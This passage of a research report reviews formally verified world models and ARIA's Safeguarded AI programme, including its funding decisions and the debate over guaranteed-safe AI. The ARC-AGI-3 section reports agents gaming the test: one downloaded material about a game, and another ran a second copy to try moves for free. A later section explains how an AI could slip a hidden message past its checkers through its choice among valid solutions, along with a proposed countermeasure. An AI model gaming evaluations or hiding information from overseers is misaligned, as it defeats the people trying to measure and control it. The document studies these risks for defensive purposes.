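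The network that fitted ellipses made better predictions because using more positions made it less sensitive to noise. A developer choosing by accuracy would therefore have rejected the network that represented forces. But if a spacecraft fires its engine halfway round an orbit, the old ellipse no longer describes its path, while the law of gravity still applies. Liu and colleagues knew that two positions are enough under Newtonian mechanics, but for an unknown system, nobody would know in advance which restriction leads to the right structure.

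### World models written as code

Language models can also write a world model as a program. People can read the program, run it and compare its predictions with what happened. WorldCoder, a 2024 system by Tang and colleagues, has a language model write Python functions that predict the result and reward of each action. According to *Schema* (2026), the system revises the functions to fit its experience and favours programs in which a plan could succeed.

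WorldCoder assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. PoE-World (2025) allows for chance by combining many small programs that each contribute to a prediction. One Life to Learn (2025) also models chance, and its agent explores without a goal or guidance. CASSANDRA (2026) points out that PoE-World and One Life to Learn use a limited kind of probability distribution and that nobody has tested them in complex random environments. It adds a step in which a language model proposes causal relations between variables.

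Games with known rules are easier. Lehrach and colleagues' Code World Models (2025) turn written rules into Python programs, as the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) explains. Search software then uses the program to try out possible moves. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduces the approach for noughts and crosses and Connect Four. A language model wrote a program from the rules and some sample games, then revised it until it predicted every tested move correctly. In Connect Four, search software using the program beat the same language model choosing moves on its own by 29 games to 1. All the experiments cost about $2 in language model fees.

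The language model in that experiment had to translate rules more than discover them, and both games are very well known. Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee good play, as the paper's title warns. A program that is right about every common position might still be wrong about a rare one that decides the game.

A correct program stays accurate over long predictions. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compares checked programs with a language model and a small neural network that each predict one step at a time. The programs stayed exact over 20 steps and outside the range of the training data, while errors built up in the other two until their predictions became useless. The method works only where someone can write the system's behaviour in terms of well-defined states. The paper leaves worlds seen only as pixels to learned models.

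### Working out the rules of ARC-AGI-3

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are a harder test because the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. As of March 2026, people could solve the games, but leading AI systems scored below 1%.

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that writes a Python model of each game. Software checks whether the model reproduces every recorded observation, and the agent regularly rewrites the model to replace special cases with simpler general rules. Another program can carry out a plan and stop as soon as a prediction fails. The agent played each of the 25 public games once, starting with no information about the game. With GPT-5.5 it solved 15 games and scored 58% on a measure that compares the number of moves it used with the number people used. With GPT-5.4 it solved eight and scored 41%.

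Rodionov discarded results from earlier versions of the test because agents could get information without working out the rules. One agent appears to have identified a game and downloaded material about it. Another seems to have started a second copy of a game, where it could try moves without using up any in the original. He closed these loopholes before the reported runs.

A later experiment separated working out the rules from writing them in a form that software can check. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of the agent:

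- one that described the rules in text
- one that also had to keep a runnable model
- one that also had to simplify the model regularly
- one that also had to reproduce every recorded observation, with software to check it

All four versions could write and run short programs. With GPT-5.5, the text version did better than the one that only had to add a runnable model. The version with checking software scored highest in all four combinations of language model and reasoning effort, sometimes by a small margin, but it used much more computing power. Each version played each game only once per combination, and scores can vary a lot between runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

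With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort setting, the text version completed every public level in 41% fewer moves than the human baseline. An agent can therefore work out unfamiliar rules and use them well without producing a model that proof software could check. The version with checking software also completed every level, using fewer than half as many moves as people, and it did so at a lower effort setting too. So an agent can produce a checkable model without becoming less capable, but the developer has to ask for the model and pay for the extra computing.

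GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, and Rodionov did not test it on hidden ones, so these results don't show how well it would do on unfamiliar games. A rule that reproduces the recorded moves can also be wrong about untried ones, as Pan and colleagues found with their agent.

### From games to open systems

Causes are unusually easy to learn in these games. A player can press a button to see what it does, and a wrong guess usually wastes only a few moves. The rules stay the same and the games are deterministic, so one failed prediction shows that the model is wrong. In the storage tank, which involved chance, it took hundreds of steps to notice a wrong probability.

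Many engineered systems are somewhere in between. Engineers designed the parts of a power grid, know roughly how they connect and can test a transformer on its own before installing it. But they can't cause a city-wide blackout to find out how one spreads, and records contain few examples. Some important quantities, such as the condition of an old cable, may be hidden. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover hidden quantities, and in most of the experiments above, the learner had everything it needed to work out the state.

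The rules themselves may change in open systems. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) notes that a small change in an agent's behaviour or surroundings can alter which causal relations the agent sees. The paper's agent learns several causal graphs and the hidden conditions that determine which one applies, and it intervenes to tell them apart. The method worked on artificial tasks and in an experiment with a robot arm. It treats changing rules as a larger set of fixed rules, so it should work best when the same conditions recur.

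People can respond in ways that have no precedent. Suppose an AI system learns that households use less electricity when the price is high, and raises the price between 6 and 8 in the evening. At first demand falls, as the model predicts. Then manufacturers sell car chargers that wait for the cheap period, and thousands of cars start charging at 8. Records from before the price change contain no such chargers, so a model could fit those records perfectly and still fail to predict the new peak.

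## Can people check the model, and can useful properties be proved against it?

People could rely on the storage tank's certificate only if three things were true. The chance of a rise had to stay between 0.3 and 0.4, which it didn't when it rained. "The tank must not overflow" had to be what people meant by safe. If a pump catches fire when the tank runs dry, for instance, that specification left out a harm. Finally, the limit on the overflow risk had to follow from the model, which was the only one of the three conditions that was certain.

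Software can fully check the proof, because the check needs only the model, the specification and the proof, which are all written down. Checking whether the model matches the world requires measurements, and checking whether the specification is right requires knowing what people want, which isn't written down in any file. Software can help with both by searching for data that contradict the model or for strange cases that the specification allows, but neither search can prove that the model or the specification is right.

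### How large a system can a proof cover?

The best-known successes of formal verification are in software. Researchers have fully verified seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which controls what other programs can do). Another success is HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Nora Ammann, in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, credits HACMS with showing that formal methods can feasibly eliminate all exploitable bugs. She adds that the large amount of skilled labour involved has kept this work from spreading.

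Controllers for physical systems are harder because they must handle chance and continuously varying quantities. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) trains one neural network as the controller and another as its certificate. The certificate does the same job as B in the tank example. It gives every state a danger score that is at most 1 at the start and at least some larger number λ in any forbidden state. The score must also fall on average at each step until the system reaches its goal. If these conditions hold, the chance of failure is at most 1/λ.

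The method worked on three simulated tasks. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) tried it on a harder one, in which a point has to cross a three-by-three grid of rooms without touching certain walls. The point moves about a tenth of a room's width per step, with some random noise. Its position can be described with just two numbers, but the 2022 method couldn't guarantee anything about the whole trip. The paper therefore divided the trip into legs between rooms and allowed up to four hours of computing for each. Nine legs passed, with guaranteed success rates between 57.7% and 75.1%. Only one complete route used just three of these legs. Their guaranteed rates were 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which gave a guarantee of 33% for the whole trip.

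In the paper's plots of this route, the point never hits a wall, so the real success rate is probably much higher than the proved rate. But a gatekeeper can rely only on what somebody has proved. Keeping the risk of the whole trip below 1 in 10,000 would require a proved risk of about 1 in 30,000 for each of the three legs. The proofs are getting tighter. The older formula needed a danger score of about 1,000 in the forbidden states to guarantee 99.9% success on one leg, while the 2023 formula needs about 100. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the approach to systems that change continuously, such as a rod that a neural controller balances upright. These systems are still very small compared with a power grid.

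Proofs about digital circuits have gone much further, partly because engineers write down a circuit's complete logic before it is built. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) uses a small neural network to prove that something in a circuit will keep happening. One example is a buffer that fills up to seven packets, empties, and fills again. The network gives each state a score. The score is 14 just after the buffer starts to empty and drops by one at each step, reaching 1 when the buffer is full again. A solver then checks whether every possible step from a state where the buffer isn't full lowers the score. If so, the buffer must always fill up again, because the score can't keep falling forever.

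The paper reports tests of this on 194 tasks from ten circuit designs. The networks had hidden layers of only eight and five neurons, and each task had a limit of five hours on an ordinary eight-thread processor.

| Tool | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Neural certificates | 93% |
| Best commercial tool tested | 80% |
| nuXmv (academic) | 60% |
| ABC (academic) | 29% |

The neural method solved none of the ten tasks from one design, a display controller, because training got stuck, while the commercial tool solved all ten. This kind of failure is harmless because it only leaves the engineer without a certificate. Most networks took less than five minutes to train. Checking took longer than training on 97% of tasks, and more than ten times as long on nearly half, so the proof step limits how large a circuit the method can handle. None of these circuits contained an AI controller, whereas the gatekeeper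 workflow needs proofs about one adapted from a frontier model, which would have far more than 13 hidden neurons.

The check also depends on software. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) points out that a mature neural network verifier is a complicated library, and that proving it correct would be nearly infeasible. Researchers have instead made one verifier produce evidence that a small certified program can check. But solvers that give probabilistic guarantees don't yet come with such checkers, and safety specifications are mostly limits on probabilities. Building these checkers requires formalising the mathematics of probability first, so for now people have to trust the solver.

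### Proving the parts separately

The room-crossing experiment divided a task into stages. Engineers can also divide a system into components, prove a property of each, and combine the results, a method called assume-guarantee reasoning. Suppose a pump's outflow never exceeds 3 litres a second as long as its voltage is normal, and a boiler is safe as long as its inflow never exceeds 4. If the pump feeds the boiler, engineers can conclude that the pair is safe whenever the voltage is normal, without analysing the combined machine.

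In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) worked out how to do this for proofs of stability. Such proofs often use a Lyapunov function, which *Dynamical Systems as Functorial Realisations of Abstract Evolution Shapes* (2026) describes as an energy-like measure of how far a system is from where it should be. For example, the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl is a Lyapunov function. Friction keeps reducing that energy, so we know the ball must settle near the bottom without having to calculate its path. If someone keeps nudging the bowl, the ball will still stay near the bottom as long as the nudges are small.

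When components push on each other, each connection can use up some of this tendency to settle. Capucci and Myers track the loss with a quantity they call slack. In the simplest case, slack is a fraction s between 0 and 1, and the measure V obeys

rate of change of V ≤ d − (1 − s) × V

where d is the size of the outside disturbance. V then settles at or below d/(1 − s). With d = 1, that limit is about 1.4 when s is 0.3. The slacks of the parts add up, so if a second connection brings the total to 0.6, the limit rises to 2.5, and at 0.9 it is 10. Once the total reaches 1, the proof no longer gives any limit, although the real system may still be stable. This is why Capucci and Myers need what they call "enough slack" before they can combine two proofs.

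The paper, which ARIA partly funded, develops the algebra and leaves practical tools to later work. If those tools are built, they could make it much easier to prove things about large systems, but they would also make the wiring diagram more important. For example, if the boiler room floods and shorts out the pump, the two components are connected in a way the diagram doesn't show, so the combined proof doesn't cover the failure.

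### What cheaper proofs can and can't do

AI systems have made formal proofs much cheaper. In 2025, Ammann reported that success rates on miniF2F, a benchmark of formalised mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% within a year. AI systems can also write software together with a proof that it is correct. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes several examples, some of which he helped to develop:

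- AutoVerus, which trains on proofs and specifications that AI wrote and software filtered, proved programs in the language Rust correct 3.6 times as often as GPT-4o did without any examples.
- VeriStruct verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules for storing data, including linked lists and hash maps.
- 3DGen read the ordinary-language documents that define internet protocols and produced verified parsers, which are programs that read incoming messages, for 20 standard formats.

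A machine can prove that a parser matches its formal specification and never corrupts the computer's memory, but this doesn't show that the specification matches the protocol document. To check that, 3DGen generates test messages and revises its draft specification. A proof about the parser also can't establish whether other computers on the network follow the document, because that is a fact about the world outside the code.

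If proofs took no effort, the tank's engineers could prove a thousand more theorems from their dry-weather data, but all of them would still depend on the assumption that p is at most 0.4. Effortless proofs might even make things worse if people treated the number of proved theorems as evidence for the model.

Proofs could help people check the model indirectly. A prover can work out what the model implies, and people can compare the results with measurements. If a grid model implies that a certain line can never carry more than 80% of its capacity, one reading of 85% shows that the model is wrong. People might not find such an easily tested prediction without a prover, but they would still need to take the measurements.

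People also have to review what the AI systems write. If AI assistants propose 200 changes to a world model each day and reviewing each one carefully takes two hours, the project needs 50 full-time reviewers. Faster proofs don't reduce that number. Lahiri describes the same problem in ordinary programming, where AI already produces code faster than people can review it.

### Does the specification say what people meant?

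Even a one-line request can be ambiguous. Lahiri gives the example of asking an AI system to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or to drop every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A program for either reading can be proved correct against its own specification, but only the user can say which specification is right.

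People can also misread a specification. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a formal specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element in the result to appear in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers rated it "strong". But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because it doesn't require the common elements to be in the result.

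An automated test found the mistake by changing a correct answer and checking whether the specification rejected the changed version. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct answer is 2, 3. If the test changes this to just 2, the specification still accepts it, so the specification must be too weak. Across the whole set, these automated tests found three specifications that people had labelled wrongly and two that copying errors had made inconsistent. That isn't enough to estimate how often reviewers miss such errors, but it is still worrying because the "strong" specification was only two lines long, and one for a power grid might run to thousands.

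Asking people about concrete cases seems to help. Lahiri and colleagues' TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a particular output would be right. For example, if 2 appears twice in both lists, should the result contain it twice? In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged 40% of AI-written code without TiCoder and 84% with it. The study was small and used benchmark problems.

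Safety specifications are harder to test in this way. Both methods need somebody who can recognise a correct answer, which is easy for a list of five numbers. For a power grid, a question might be "Is a two-hour blackout in one district acceptable if it prevents a 1% chance of a city-wide one?" Stakeholders may disagree about the answer, and working out which cases to ask about requires a world model that already contains the possible harms. Specifications written by AI can also be useful and still miss most errors. On a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, conditions written by language models caught one in eight.

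A correct specification can still allow many solutions, and an AI system could use its choice among them to pass hidden information past the people checking it. If 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the specification, the choice of schedule can carry a ten-bit message. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only one. The system can then either give that answer or refuse, so it controls at most one bit. Designers could make a solution unique by asking for the cheapest safe schedule and adding a rule for ties. But proving that no cheaper safe schedule exists is usually much harder than proving that one schedule is safe. Ammann would also accept a weaker requirement that limits how much information the choice can carry.

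### Does the model match the world?

Andrew Dickson argued against relying on formal verification for AI safety in a 2024 essay, and Ammann replied in 2025. They disagree mainly about this check. Dickson argues that any proof will apply only to a rough approximation of the world. Ammann agrees that the model will never be exact, but says it only has to be sound, meaning that everything it implies about the world is true. A model that sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a pipe's temperature can be sound without predicting the exact temperature.

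Her distinction is right, and it makes the task easier than Dickson suggests. But a sound claim can still be too loose to be useful. "Below 50" is enough to prove the pipe safe if it melts at 60 degrees, but if it melts at 45, somebody has to find a tighter claim that is still true. One commenter on *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that sound models can be tight enough to be useful. That is too sweeping, since engineers routinely do this for circuits, but Ammann's own example doesn't refute it. She describes a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned in a simulation. The designers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was good enough to beat most people. As she acknowledges, nobody has proved a limit on how far the springs differ from real rubber.

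Ammann would use a runtime monitor to detect such differences. The guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks that, so monitoring is still useful despite the same commenter's objection that a real guarantee would make it pointless.

Dickson also argues that a proof needs very detailed data about the starting state. Ammann replies that a model can use ranges instead of exact values. That works if the ranges stay narrow. In a system where small errors double every hour, an uncertainty of 0.01 degrees grows to about 10 degrees in ten hours, and the model can rule out very little. Ammann accepts this limit and says the approach suits domains where chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate.

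One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified its landing software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail. Ammann agrees that today's verified systems are simpler than the ones she hopes for, but she is betting that AI will make it possible to verify more complex ones.

Critics and advocates make different assumptions about how strong the guarantees are meant to be. Dickson says that advocates mostly want to prove a failure rate of 0%. Ammann and a reply posted under the name Agustin_Martinez_Suñe both point out that the specification can itself be a limit on a probability. This is a fair defence of Dalrymple and colleagues, but Dickson was also answering Tegmark and Omohundro, who write as if proof could rule out some harms entirely.

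The sharpest disagreement is about biology. Dickson argues that nobody can prove a DNA sequence harmless without simulating a virus in a whole human body, perhaps for years. He notes that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann answers that a proof needs much less. Software could show that a virus can't infect people by comparing each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells and modelling whether any pair would let the virus in. Each comparison would involve a patch of cell membrane only about 100 nanometres in radius. She accepts that the test would also block some helpful gene therapies, and that the full defence system she describes is beyond current capabilities.

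Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, thinks even this kind of modelling is far out of reach. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said such proposals would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He pointed out that biologists still don't know what much human RNA does, and that the modelling would require quantum chemistry.

Ammann's answer also changes the specification. Dickson asked for proof that a sequence causes no harm, while Ammann's test would show that a virus can't enter a cell. Narrowing the specification is often a sensible way to make the model manageable, but the second check is then whether the narrower property is enough. Here it clearly isn't, because one of Dickson's examples is DNA that somebody inserts into a human cell with a gene-editing tool, which doesn't need a virus that can get in by itself.

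Dickson expects AI to help with proofs, but doubts it will help enough with models and specifications until it is dangerously capable. Ammann thinks fairly ordinary AI assistants would be enough, and cites WorldCoder as early evidence. The later experiments with ARC-AGI-3 support her view on writing models, but they provide little evidence about domains where experiments are slow or dangerous, so Dickson may still be right about those.

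Finally, Dickson asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These could show that a computer is running the approved program, but somebody would still have to inspect a worn valve to know whether it closes.

### Where the checks are easiest

Ammann recommends the approach for domains that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and thinks there are more of these than people expect. She doesn't recommend it for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. She is also wary of using it for problems that depend on what particular people do, unless individual differences average out.

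Averaging can work very well. If a million households each use 1 kilowatt on average, and each household's use typically varies by 1 kilowatt independently of the others, total demand typically varies by only about 0.1%. But car chargers that all start at eight o'clock are responding to the same price, so their demand doesn't average out.

A domain is favourable if people understand how it behaves, can measure its state and can limit the ways an AI system affects it.

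| System | Is its behaviour well understood? | Can people measure its state? | Are the AI system's effects limited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital circuit | Yes, because engineers designed its logic | Yes | Yes, to defined outputs |
| Grid controller | Mostly, apart from how customers respond | Mostly, but some equipment faults are hidden | Yes, if it can only set generators |
| DNA screening | Only in part | The sequence, but not its effects in every body | No, because people can use approved DNA in many ways |
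| Public chatbot | No | No, because nobody sees what readers do next | No |

The first two rows cover useful work but leave out many of the dangers that make people want a guarantee. Ammann answers that verified software and infrastructure would still leave attackers, human or AI, with fewer targets. A commenter who thought most of the plan unworkable in the near term still defended its cybersecurity part, and ARIA's programme has since moved in that direction. Hatfield-Dodds also likes the idea of AI tools that produce verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for working on AI safety. Another commenter on *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used the most capable systems only for tasks they could formally verify.

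## What did ARIA bet on, and how has the bet changed?

ARIA committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI to find out whether these ideas would work on systems that people depend on. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple, its first director, planned to finish with a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing a power grid or organising clinical trials. The AI system would have to beat existing operations on performance and robustness, and full deployment in that field would have to be worth billions of pounds.

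An ARIA programme also has to aim for something that is unlikely to happen without ARIA. In 2024, when very few people were working on quantitative safety guarantees, it was easy to argue that the programme met this requirement. By late 2025 that was harder to argue about part of the programme, and ARIA cancelled that part.

### Three claims to refute

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, and each would try to refute one claim that the plan was impossible.

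- **Scaffolding:** Sceptics claim that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. The programme would build a tool that experts on power grids or epidemics could use to write models and specifications without being mathematicians.
- **Machine learning:** Even with a specification, training an AI system that provably meets it might not be economically competitive. One team would train a controller for an important system, in simulation, and show that it had a proved limit on risk and still outperformed controllers without one.
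- **Applications:** Even if such controllers existed, companies might prefer ordinary AI. The programme would get at least one organisation to use a certified system in its real operations.

Dalrymple thought that success in any one area would be valuable, but that only success in all three would show a viable path to safe transformative AI.

ARIA released the money in stages. It began with £3.5 million for theory (ARIA, 2024). For machine learning, it offered £1 million for up to five teams to develop proposals, to be followed by a single £18 million grant (ARIA, 2025). The winner had to be a non-profit with strong security, because Dalrymple expected the methods to make AI easier to misuse as well as less prone to accidents. A method for making AI systems meet any specification would also work for a harmful specification.

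### When waiting becomes rational

The programme also had a political aim. A developer that accepts the delays of a safer design may lose to a rival that doesn't. Dalrymple hoped to create a scientific consensus that the safer path would take less than 15 years and meanwhile yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. He argued that it would then be rational for rivals to agree to take that path.

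An appendix to his 2024 thesis supports this with a game between two players, who each choose a safe or a mainstream design. An accident is worth 0 to both players, and winning the race with a mainstream system that turns out well is worth 1. The main assumptions are:

- A mainstream design has a 50% chance of causing an accident, and a safe one has a 0.6% chance.
- If a mainstream design wins and there is no accident, the loser gets 0.1. A safe winner shares the benefits, so the loser gets 99% as much as the winner.
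- Players who make the same choice are equally likely to win. A safe player racing a mainstream one wins 5% of the time.
- For the first T years, safe AI yields only a fraction α₀ of what mainstream AI would. After that it yields the full amount.

Money now is worth more than money later, so the model discounts the future by 5.33% a year, which was the US central bank's interest rate. The value of the safe path, as a fraction of the mainstream one, is then

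α = α₀(1 − γ^T) + γ^T, where γ = 1/1.0533

Dalrymple forecast a ten-year delay and a 16.9% yield for a successful programme, which makes α about 0.66. The players' expected payoffs are as follows.

| | The other player chooses safe | The other player chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Choose safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Choose mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

For example, a player who races against a safe opponent gets 0.51. That player wins 95% of the time but has an accident in half of those cases, so winning contributes 0.475. The rest comes from the 5% of cases in which the safe player wins and shares.

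Each player does best by copying the other, so both choosing safe designs and both racing are stable outcomes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A successful programme would therefore make cooperation possible without ensuring it. With these payoffs, a player should choose the safe design only if the other is at least 57% likely to do the same.

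Longer delays change the game. A later edition of Dalrymple's thesis puts the perception in 2024 at 30 years and 3%, and hopes that a successful programme would change it to 13 years and 6%. The formula gives these payoffs:

| Delay and yield | Both choose safe | Racing a safe opponent | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years, 16.9% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 13 years, 6% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 20 years, 5% | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
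| 30 years, 3% | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

At 30 years, both players would rather race than both choose safe designs. At 20 years, both would be better off with safe designs, but each could gain by breaking an agreement to use them. At 13 years, the agreement is barely stable, because each player would have to be about 87% sure that the other will choose the safe design before choosing it too.

The delay matters much more than the yield. Cooperation is stable with a delay of about 13 years even if safe AI earns nothing in the meantime, but a 20-year delay requires a yield of about 23%. Cooperation isn't quite stable at the two headline thresholds of 15 years and 5%, since a 5% yield is enough for a delay of about 14 years, and 15 years requires about 9%.

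The model depends heavily on the 50% chance of an accident, which Dalrymple calls "minimally confident" and derives from a mathematical rule for choosing a probability without favouring either outcome, rather than from evidence. A developer who puts the chance at 30% would get 0.70 by racing a safe opponent and 0.66 by cooperating and accepting the ten-year delay. Cooperation needs both players to put the chance above about 34%, or above about 9% if they discount the future by only 1% a year. A programme that proves things about safe designs can shorten the expected delay, but it does little to persuade a confident developer that mainstream designs are dangerous.

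### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work

ARIA had set 1 October 2025 as the deadline for the £18 million grant and planned for the work to run from early 2026 to the end of 2027, but it never made the award. In an interview that November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway, and told colleagues he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the process immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

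This decision was sensible by ARIA's own criterion. A public funder gains little by paying for something that AI companies are about to build. The later ARC-AGI-3 experiments support part of Dalrymple's forecast. They showed that general-purpose models can now write world models that software can check, at least for small games.

But besides writing models and finding proofs, the cancelled work would have included training a controller to be easy to verify and comparing it with uncertified ones. AI companies have less reason to do that, because most of their customers don't ask for proofs. The claim that certified controllers can't compete is therefore untested, and will remain so until somebody runs the comparison, even if general-purpose models improve.

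The cancellation also changed who would control the results. The 2024 plan kept the machine-learning methods inside one secure non-profit, whose board would decide what to release. ARIA now expects frontier companies to develop the abilities, and it will publish its tools as open source partly so that those companies can train models with them. Dalrymple sees a benefit in this because a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests. But the companies may also use the improved models for other purposes, which ARIA will not control.

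ARIA moved the £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, to the area now called tooling. The toolkit, previously for certifying control systems, would now also cover software, hardware and groups of AI agents working together.

### Less time and less hope of agreement

In January 2026, Mint reported that Dalrymple had warned, in remarks to the Guardian, against assuming that advanced AI systems are reliable. He said the science needed to ensure their reliability was "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure", and suggested that the next best thing was to control and mitigate the downsides. He also thought that within five years machines might do most economically valuable tasks better and more cheaply than people.

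This doesn't mean he had given up on gatekeepers, which are supposed to work even when nobody can trust the AI system inside them. But his forecast is hard to reconcile with the 2024 theory of change. A programme that ends in late 2027 would leave only about three years to build a scientific consensus and negotiate an agreement before AI reached that level. Companies would then be expected to hold back for another ten years under the agreement.

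Dalrymple was still programme director in January. By May he had become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann had replaced him. She had worked on the programme since before its launch and, according to ARIA's programme page, had effectively run it alongside him. The tooling teams kept their contracts, funding and objectives.

In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann no longer treats the agreement between rivals as the main route to impact, because she considers timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. She puts societal resilience first, which in practice means making software and infrastructure harder to attack, whatever AI systems other people build. Dalrymple's thesis already included defending humanity against rogue AI as an eventual use of certified systems, so Ammann has made one of his later steps the main aim.

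This makes the bet much easier to win, because a verified component protects the people who use it even if nobody else adopts one, whereas the agreement was worth little unless every leading developer joined. Winning would also achieve less. Secure software makes it harder for a dangerous AI system to carry out an attack, but it doesn't stop anyone from building such a system, and it offers little protection against a system that works by persuading people.

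### From power grids to secure software

ARIA also abandoned the planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems. Teams from the first round could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

ARIA says on its page that it changed course because rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The original aim was to demonstrate a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. If companies had kept their most dangerous systems off the open market, customers might have had to use them through gatekeepers. Once similar systems are openly available, customers can bypass the gatekeepers. This is a good reason to expect less from the original plan, but it isn't evidence about whether a certified grid controller would work or whether a grid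 operator would buy one.

The replacement is a competition to build secure software. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly use the internet instead of dedicated wires. In May 2026, ARIA widened this to other security-critical software in a call for proposals and offered £20 million. It has since announced eight projects worth £22 million, whose targets include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. It is accepting more proposals on a rolling basis.

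Software suits the method well, and the main obstacle has been the labour it takes. Verifying the seL4 microkernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. ARIA is betting that AI can remove most of that labour, and cites a benchmark in which language models had to write programs that provably met a given specification. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in a verified form of Rust and 27% in Lean.

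The call covers only attacks that exploit how code behaves. It excludes attacks that deceive staff, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers or physically eavesdrop on hardware. ARIA estimates that the covered attacks account for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave most of the damage for other defences to prevent.

The projects work in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, and then an independent "red team" spends a week trying to break it. In the last week the builders study the results and choose their next target. Red-teaming is a good way to look for errors in the specification and assumptions, which a proof can't reveal. The first cycle was due to start on 1 September 2026 and would end in late October, so there is little to judge yet.

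### What the teams have delivered

ARIA funded nine teams to work on applications in the first round, two of them led from Oxford, according to *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025). The original thesis described this round as small, part-time projects to study what users need and draft models by hand, so nobody should have expected a finished controller from it.

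ARIA's page highlights one of these projects, on drug supply chains. A start-up called HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, built a library of mathematical models of the processes, and identified the most promising uses for certified AI. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. That is useful preparation, but ARIA doesn't report a controller with a proved limit on risk. The page also gives no results for power grids or complex business processes, two of Dalrymple's original suggestions.

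The theory work has produced more. In August 2026, ARIA listed 22 theory projects, 15 active and seven closed. Capucci and Myers, whose method combines proofs about separate components, each lead one of the active projects. Together, the teams are supposed to produce one dissertation-length document that defines languages for world models, specifications, controllers and proof certificates. In May 2026, Ammann still described this definition as a goal of the programme.

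This kind of progress doesn't satisfy people who wanted to see the whole workflow work on a small example. The co-author of the 2023 explanation who complained about the missing *Super Mario* prototype judged the plan on track politically but not technically. In their view, Dalrymple had done much better than expected at winning funding and building coalitions, but he seemed to have jumped to the third stage of a four-stage roadmap. They argued that if the prototype was as simple as the plan suggested, somebody should have built it by then, and that if it wasn't, people needed to know. A later commenter pointed out that ARIA had since used a funding call to ask for small prototypes in settings such as Atari games.

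The complaint seems fair, and the cancellation has made it stronger. The machine-learning team would have had to train a controller and prove something about it, which is the part a prototype would test. Pan and colleagues' proofs about puzzle games are close to what the co-author wanted, but the games involve no chance, so they don't need credal sets.

### Which assumptions were tested?

Events since 2024 have tested some of the programme's assumptions, while others lost their funding before anyone could test them.

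| Assumption in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Modelling and proof search need specially trained AI | Dropped, because general-purpose models improved faster than expected |
| The most dangerous AI might not become openly available | ARIA considers it false |
| Rival developers could agree on gatekeepers in time | ARIA thinks it less likely and no longer relies on it |
| Certified controllers can outperform uncertified ones | Untested, because ARIA cancelled the comparison |
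| Organisations will use certified controllers for physical systems | Untested, because ARIA dropped the second round |
| Experts can specify real-world safety in a formal language | Still part of the tooling, but not yet demonstrated |
| A small trusted checker lets people use proofs from AI they don't trust | Still part of the tooling, and now central to the cybersecurity work |

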